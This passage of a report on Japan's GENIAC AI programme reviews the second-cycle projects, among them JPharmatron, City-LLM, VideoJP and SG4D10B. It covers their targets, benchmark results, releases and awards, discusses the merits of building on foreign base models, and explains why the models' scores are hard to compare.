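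EQUES met one of its three original targets, which was to beat existing models of similar size. It missed the other two, which were to score more than 70% on the pharmacist exam and to achieve results comparable to GPT-4's on tasks that imitate work at a drug company. In the paper, the researchers present JPharmatron as a practical first baseline and write that beating GPT-4o was not their goal.

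The main attraction is the low cost of training. The training run in the paper took 444 GPU-hours, which would cost 222,000 yen at an assumed 500 yen per GPU-hour. This excludes data preparation and probably many experiments, but it suggests that a company could repeat the final training run cheaply.

EQUES offers JPharmatron-7B under CC BY-SA 4.0, which allows commercial use if users credit EQUES and share adapted versions on the same terms. EQUES intends the model for paperwork and research and has not validated it for medical use. Downloaders must agree to share their contact details. A March 2026 copy of Ono's *JPharmatron-7B* page shows 29 downloads in the previous month. This is only a rough sign of low demand, because a company could download the model once and use it every day. EQUES also sells QAI, a quality-assurance service for the drug industry, but was already presenting it in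 January 2025, before finishing JPharmatron.

The tests may outlast the model. Another group used YakugakuQA for tokyotech-llm's *Medical-Qwen3-Swallow-8B*, which scored 64.1%, slightly above JPharmatron.

### The other six projects

The table shows how the remaining projects stood in January 2025, about halfway through the cycle. It combines the developers' mid-term reports with their original release plans. The accuracy figures come from the developers.

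| Developer | Starting point | Progress by January 2025 | Planned release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricoh | Tests combining Qwen's image reader with Llama | Gains on its own chart-reading test, using small models | Release of models that contain no customer data |
| AI inside | Its own language model | Accuracy on the line items of business forms up from 76.0% to 83.9% | Use in its own form-reading services |
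| Future | Llama 3.1 | 8B model ahead of Llama on some tests, 70B model not yet started | Release of the 8B model |
| Karakuri | Trials of several open models, including Qwen2-VL | New Japanese data on how people operate computers | Release for commercial use, and use in its own customer support services |
| Kotoba | Its speech work from the first cycle | Near real-time interpreting from Japanese into several languages | Preview for possible customers |
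| Ubitus, Deepreneur | Llama | 76.06% on TMMLU+, an exam in Traditional Chinese, in a trial with Llama 3.3-70B | Release of a 405B model, and tourism applications |

The Japanese text and code that Future had selected before the project were so noisy that training on them made the model steadily worse. The scores recovered only after the team inspected the data by hand and wrote rules to filter it. AI inside made its largest gain on the narrow task of recognizing ticked boxes, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 93.1%.

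Yokogawa Digital, an industrial consultancy, showed interest in becoming a Kotoba customer at a GENIAC matching event but did not sign a contract there. About 40% of the staff in one of its departments do not speak Japanese as their first language, and it wanted better simultaneous interpreting for meetings. GENIAC held another matching event on 27 May 2025, after the grants had ended, with 18 of the selected companies and about 120 other participants.

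Ricoh has since released a newer model from the third cycle. AI News NQ Analysis' *Ricoh Develops Multimodal Large Language Model with Reasoning Performance* (2026) describes a 32B model for documents with charts and tables, and a free 8B version. Their names show that Ricoh built both on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

### The awards of June 2025

The developers presented their results in Tokyo on 9 June 2025. A senior METI official handed out five awards, and METI says the participating companies voted for the winners. Preferred Networks and its subsidiary won the award for social implementation, METI's term for deployment, and the corporate award for contributions to the GENIAC community. Kotoba won the presentation award, and Woven by Toyota won the best model award.

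The votes show what other companies in the programme thought of the work and are not an independent test. METI does not report the criteria or the number of votes. The deployment award fits Preferred Networks' record of selling its models to public bodies. Kotoba's award was for its presentation and is not evidence of how well its speech model works.

### Does building on foreign models help Japan?

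At least five of the ten developers built on American or Chinese models: ABEJA, EQUES, Future, Ricoh, and Ubitus with Deepreneur. The terms of the call allowed this, but it arguably does little for Japan's ability to develop AI. A team that adapts Qwen does not learn how to train a large model from scratch. The team also depends on Alibaba for the next version and can inherit faults that are hard to trace, such as the stray Chinese in ABEJA's output.

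Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes real skill, and Stockmark had to work out for itself how to do it. In the first cycle, Preferred Networks had time to train its 100-billion-parameter model only once, so a failed attempt would have left it with no model to show.

The argument for adaptation is that it gives users a good model sooner and for much less money. Training compute is commonly estimated at six calculations per parameter per token, a formula that reproduces Preferred Networks' figure for its 31B model. For ABEJA's 32B model and 100 billion tokens, it gives 19,200 × 10¹⁸ calculations, about a nineteenth as many as for Preferred Networks' model. Yet ABEJA's model did far better on JMMLU and about equally well on questions specific to Japan. The comparison leaves out what Alibaba spent on Qwen, which Japanese taxpayers did not pay for.

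The other developers trained from scratch but still used other companies' models. Stockmark used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to generate the data for fine-tuning the beta version of its 100B model. Preferred Networks created mathematics problems mainly with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and used an NVIDIA model to rank its own models' answers.

The case for adapting a foreign model is stronger for a product in one field, such as pharmacy, than for the programme as a whole. EQUES could hardly have justified training a general model from scratch when it could start from Qwen. But if every developer adapted foreign models, Japan would have little to fall back on should Alibaba or Meta stop releasing new ones or tighten their licences. Preferred Networks and Stockmark reduce that risk somewhat, though at a much higher cost per model.

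## What the vision, driving and science developers released

The other nine projects produced models for driving, city cameras, images, video and science. Turing, AIdeaLab, AiHUB, DataGrid and NABLAS each released at least one model, and SyntheticGestalt released test data. METI and NEDO published a one-page results sheet for each project. The sheets for Woven by Toyota, Humanome Lab and JAMSTEC list no public model, dataset or code.

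### Woven by Toyota: video from city streets

Woven by Toyota wanted a model that could describe what people and vehicles do on a street, and when. Its City-LLM takes in video and text and produces text:

1. A video encoder turns the frames of a clip into lists of numbers that represent what appears in them and how it moves.
2. A connector converts these lists into a form that a language model can process alongside words.
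3. A language model writes a description or an answer, one token at a time.

According to NEDO's project summaries, the company planned to train the connector from scratch and fine-tune the language model. Models of this kind usually learn from captioned clips by predicting each token of the caption from the clip and the preceding tokens.

Quan Kong, who led the project, told GENIAC that many models understand space well but struggle with changes over time. For example, a single frame may not show whether a car is turning left or right. The team therefore worked with video from the start and captioned individual people and objects as well as whole scenes. Kong kept the model to 7 or 8 billion parameters so the team could try ideas quickly and later run it on small devices as well as in the cloud.

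By January 2025 the team had completed 83% of a planned dataset of 600 million video-text pairs, according to GENIAC. It used more than 50 of its own filters to improve the data's quality. At that point it had trained on only about 20 million pairs and 2 million instruction examples. The dataset later reached its full size, but METI does not report how much of it the final model used.

The team tested the video encoder separately on Kinetics400, a public collection of clips of human actions. The encoder identified 85.41% of the actions correctly, against a target of 80%. The finished model scored 72.05% on MVBench, a public test with multiple-choice questions about short videos. METI reports that on 30 April 2025 this was the best score on the test's leaderboard and the second best when including results in papers.

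Woven by Toyota also tried the model at a crossing in Toyota City, where it set up cameras to study near misses with pedestrians. It used hard-braking signals from vehicles to find the relevant moments in the footage, and the model then described what had happened. The trial therefore did not test whether the model could spot danger unaided. METI does not say how many near misses the system found or overlooked.

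METI reports that Woven by Toyota also won the June 2025 vote for the GENIAC Model Award. Its first place on an international leaderboard may have helped, because other developers could easily recognise that result. The company had planned to publish code for using the model and to describe its methods in papers.

In April 2026 Toyota and its subsidiary Woven by Toyota presented the Woven City AI Vision Engine, a model that combines camera footage with data from vehicles and users to detect risks. Woven by Toyota was testing it with UCC Japan in a proof of concept at Woven City, Toyota's test ground near Mount Fuji. Toyota intends to use the model in its next generation of driver-assistance systems and in Arene, its software platform for cars, according to WardsAuto. Toyota claims that the model is among the world's best, citing the MVBench leaderboard. The engine appears to have grown out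 of City-LLM, judging by their shared developer, purpose and benchmark.

### AIdeaLab: video from openly licensed material

AIdeaLab released VideoJP, a model that generates short videos from descriptions in Japanese or English. It made the model for creators who avoid video generators because the developers may have trained them on clips without permission, and trained it mainly on material under open licences such as CC BY and CC0. Anyone can download VideoJP from AIdeaLab under the Apache 2.0 licence.

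The company used a method called rectified flow, in which a model learns to turn random noise into video. During training, the program mixes a real clip *x* with noise *n*:

mixture = (1 − t) × x + t × n

Here *t* runs from 0 (only the clip) to 1 (only noise). The model receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the clip's description, and must predict the difference *n − x*. If one number in the clip is 0.8, the noise is 0.2 and *t* is 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −0.6. Subtracting half of −0.6 from 0.5 gives back 0.8. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and makes such corrections in small steps.

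AIdeaLab found no public training code that applied this method to video, so it combined parts of existing programs. It increased its lightweight model from the planned 1 billion parameters to 2 billion because the smaller version performed too poorly.

The company measured its three models by Fréchet video distance (FVD), for which a separate network converts real and generated clips into numerical features:

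FVD = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the features for real and generated clips, S₁ and S₂ are matrices that describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FVD is better. If there were only one feature, with an average of 3 in real clips and 5 in generated ones and the same variation in both, the FVD would be 4.

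| Model | Target FVD | Result | Comparison by human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 545 or less | 275 | None reported |
| General | 545 or less | 804 | Beat CogVideoX-2B in 96% of pairs at following instructions |
| Anime | 100 or less | 851 | Beat Kling 2.0 in 75% of pairs at looking like Japanese anime |

AIdeaLab met one target and missed two, according to NEDO's results sheet for the project, *動画生成AI基盤モデルと動画生成AIプラットフォームの開発*. The general model's score was 48% above the limit and the anime model's was more than eight times the limit, so NEDO is wrong to describe both misses as close to the target.

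The human comparisons are more favourable. Judges preferred AIdeaLab's videos to those from Kling 2.0, a strong commercial product, but their preference concerned only how Japanese the anime looked. It does not show that AIdeaLab's videos had better motion or fewer errors. NEDO does not give the number of judges or pairs of videos.

AIdeaLab released its light model, apparently VideoJP, with code for evaluating it, and published a technical paper on its general model. It had only begun to look for beta testers for its anime model. Yasunori Ozaki of AIdeaLab won the individual award for contributions to the GENIAC community.

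AIdeaLab received support again in the third cycle, when NEDO chose its plan for two more video models and a study of user satisfaction. It has also released *AnimeGen I2V*, a GENIAC-supported model that animates still images, under Apache 2.0. The model builds on Alibaba's video model Wan 2.2, which was probably a better starting point than AIdeaLab's own models. But AIdeaLab made VideoJP to offer assurance about permissions, and that is harder to do with AnimeGen I2V because AIdeaLab did not choose the videos on which Alibaba trained Wan.

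### SyntheticGestalt: up to 10 billion molecules

Drug companies often have few measurements of the property they want to predict, such as whether a compound reaches the brain. SyntheticGestalt tried to make up for this with SG4D10B, a foundation model trained on the 3D structures of up to 10 billion compounds. The model converts a molecule's structure into numerical features. Developers can then train a much smaller model on these features and a few laboratory results to predict a drug's effects or side effects.

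The programme's reports do not explain what SG4D10B was pre-trained to predict. In its mid-term report, SyntheticGestalt said it represented compounds in "3D and 4D" and had to change the model's architecture to handle them, but it did not define the fourth dimension.

The company tested the model on the Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), a public collection of drug-discovery tasks with leaderboards. It used a "scaffold split", which keeps molecules with similar core structures from appearing in both the training and the test data. This is closer to the work of a chemist looking for a new kind of drug than a random split is, because with a random split a model can score well when the test molecules are near copies of those in the training data.

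SyntheticGestalt aimed for a top-three place on all 23 main TDC tasks, 21 of which were still available at the end. But according to METI, it reached the top three on only four, with one first place, two second places and one third. METI does not name the four tasks or give the model's rank on the other 17. The company planned further work to improve these results.

It also paid for new test data. Enamine, a chemical supplier in Kyiv, measured whether 1,905 small compounds attached to any of four proteins. It tested another 50 compounds for passage into the brain, stability in the presence of human liver enzymes, and toxicity under light. SyntheticGestalt published the data on GitHub. With only 50 compounds in the second set, one extra correct prediction raises accuracy by two percentage points. METI does not report how well SG4D10B predicted any of these measurements or mention the small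 public version of the model that SyntheticGestalt had promised.

The drug company Taiho Pharmaceutical (2025) described SG4D10B in a news release that June, along with its own drug-discovery platform, Cysteinomix. The release suggests interest from industry but does not show that the model has helped to find a drug.

GENIAC has since supported SyntheticGestalt in producing data. In its plan for the new project, METI calls the shortage of uniformly collected data the biggest obstacle to AI for molecules. SyntheticGestalt intends to run more than 100,000 physics-based simulations of how strongly compounds bind to 100 proteins, and to check them against about 10,000 laboratory measurements. It also plans to sell the dataset by subscription and train a model to replace the slow simulations. In August 2026, Enamine (2026) announced that it will make and test promising compounds that SyntheticGestalt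 chooses for 100 proteins. This appears to be the laboratory side of the project.

### Results of the remaining six

The table shows the main results and what outsiders can obtain. The scores come from the official results sheets.

| Developer | Model | Main result | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Heron-NVILA for images and Japanese text, 1B to 33B, and a driving model | 4.84 on the Heron leaderboard, 6.53 on the CARLA driving simulator's | Models and two datasets, MOMIJI and STRIDE-QA |
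| AiHUB | Image generator trained from scratch, and an anime version | Image quality similar to existing models' with 1/200 of the data | Weights of the base model and code to run it |
| DataGrid | Image and video generators, deepfake detector | Video FVD of 37.78, missing the target of 32. Detector met all targets | One image model, one video model, some code |
| NABLAS | NABLA-VL for images and text, and a food version | 29.15 on JDocQA, a Japanese document test, ahead of GPT-4o | NABLA-VL, training code and a question dataset |
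| Humanome Lab | CellScribe, 0.3B, for gene activity in cells | Prediction error of 0.295, against 0.32 for the rival scFoundation | None named |
| JAMSTEC | 70B language model for climate adaptation | 20% gain in climate knowledge over the model it started from | No model named, but a journal paper |

Turing has gone furthest toward use on the road. During the cycle it drove for more than 3,500 hours in Tokyo to collect data, and used more than 100 hours of it to build STRIDE-QA, a dataset that links video, language and driving actions. It also collected 249 million images with Japanese text for the MOMIJI dataset. METI reports that Turing made all the models and data from the project public. Turing's result on CARLA, a driving simulator, is hard to interpret because METI does not give competing systems' scores.

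In March 2026, Turing (2026) announced that a model combining vision, language and action had controlled a car on public roads in real time, which it called a first for Japan. It also released another dataset, RACER, and DriveTiTok, a tool that converts images into tokens. In May, NEDO selected the company for a fourth time, for robot foundation models (Turing, 2026). In June, also under GENIAC, Turing began joint research with the carmaker Subaru and the parts supplier Denso on what it calls "physical foundation models" for self-driving systems (Turing, 2026). Later grants contributed to these steps, so they are only partly a result of the second cycle. The work is still research, and drivers cannot yet buy a car with the system.

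DataGrid built its video model by training Open-Sora-Plan, an existing open model, on about 160,000 royalty-free videos, but trained its image model from scratch. In NEDO's *ユーザー意図を反映する選択的編集能力を備えたVision系基盤モデルの開発*, DataGrid described the video model as the best open one available for further training as of May 2025. It did not release the deepfake detector.

AiHUB trained a model for realistic images and then an anime version, using a limited set of material it had permission to use. METI says AiHUB released the base model under Apache 2.0 and promised a technical report on the design. METI describes the release as intended for researchers, but the licence also allows commercial use. AiHUB planned to build the technology into its tool for anime studios.

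NABLAS's project was about food and retail, which its best published score barely measures. That score is on JDocQA, a test of whether a model can answer questions about documents with charts and tables. According to METI, the company also made a food version of the model, along with tools that collect reviews and detect trends. NABLAS (2025) demonstrated the food version at a Japanese AI conference in May 2025, where visitors could see it answer questions about the food trade in a chat.

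Humanome Lab gathered data on about 900 million cells and kept the best 300 million, three times as many as it had planned to use. Its CellScribe model had an error about 7.8% lower than scFoundation's, but METI does not say whether both models were tested on the same cells.

JAMSTEC had planned two models of about 8 billion parameters but finished with one of 70 billion. METI reports that JAMSTEC fine-tuned Llama 3.3 Swallow, a version of Meta's model trained further in Japan, on academic papers and the latest United Nations climate assessment. NEDO therefore seems to have counted Swallow as Japanese under the call's fine-tuning rule, despite its foreign base, unless JAMSTEC also did enough training to count as continued pre-training.

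### Why these models are hard to compare

Most of the language developers could use the same tests, but a model of gene activity and a model of street scenes have no task in common. Even similar projects may not produce comparable scores. AIdeaLab and DataGrid both reported FVD, where lower is better, for general video models, and scored 804 and 37.78. The gap may not reflect the quality of the models, because FVD also depends on the real clips chosen for comparison and on the number, length and resolution of the videos. The companies' targets, 545 and 32, were almost as far apart as their results, which suggests that they used different set-ups.

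Scores are hard to check when the data are private. Woven by Toyota has not published its 600 million videos, so outsiders cannot check whether they overlap with a test or tell how much of the model's performance comes from the data. The data that matter most to customers are often the least likely to become public, because drug companies, studios or retailers own them.

Some developers also write their own tests. JAMSTEC's researchers worked with Kochi University and the AI company Ridge-i on a language model that can look up figures in climate projections. Kochi University (2026) reports that the method performed very well on a climatology benchmark the team had built. Developers who choose both the training material and the questions can easily favour the topics their model knows best, even without meaning to.

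The team also applied the model to Kumagaya, a city in Saitama Prefecture. The model proposed a plan to prevent heatstroke, based on probabilities of future temperature rises. Kochi University presents this as a proof of concept. It does not show that the plan is better than one the city's staff would write, or that Kumagaya has adopted it.

A developer's own benchmark is more useful once other teams can run it. JAMSTEC originally planned to publish its benchmark, and another group has already used EQUES's pharmacist exam. Until projects are tested on the same benchmarks, their scores can mislead readers about which did better. SyntheticGestalt was compared with every team on the TDC leaderboards, and JAMSTEC only with the model it had started from, so SyntheticGestalt's four top-three places out of 21 are not necessarily a weaker result than JAMSTEC's 20% gain.
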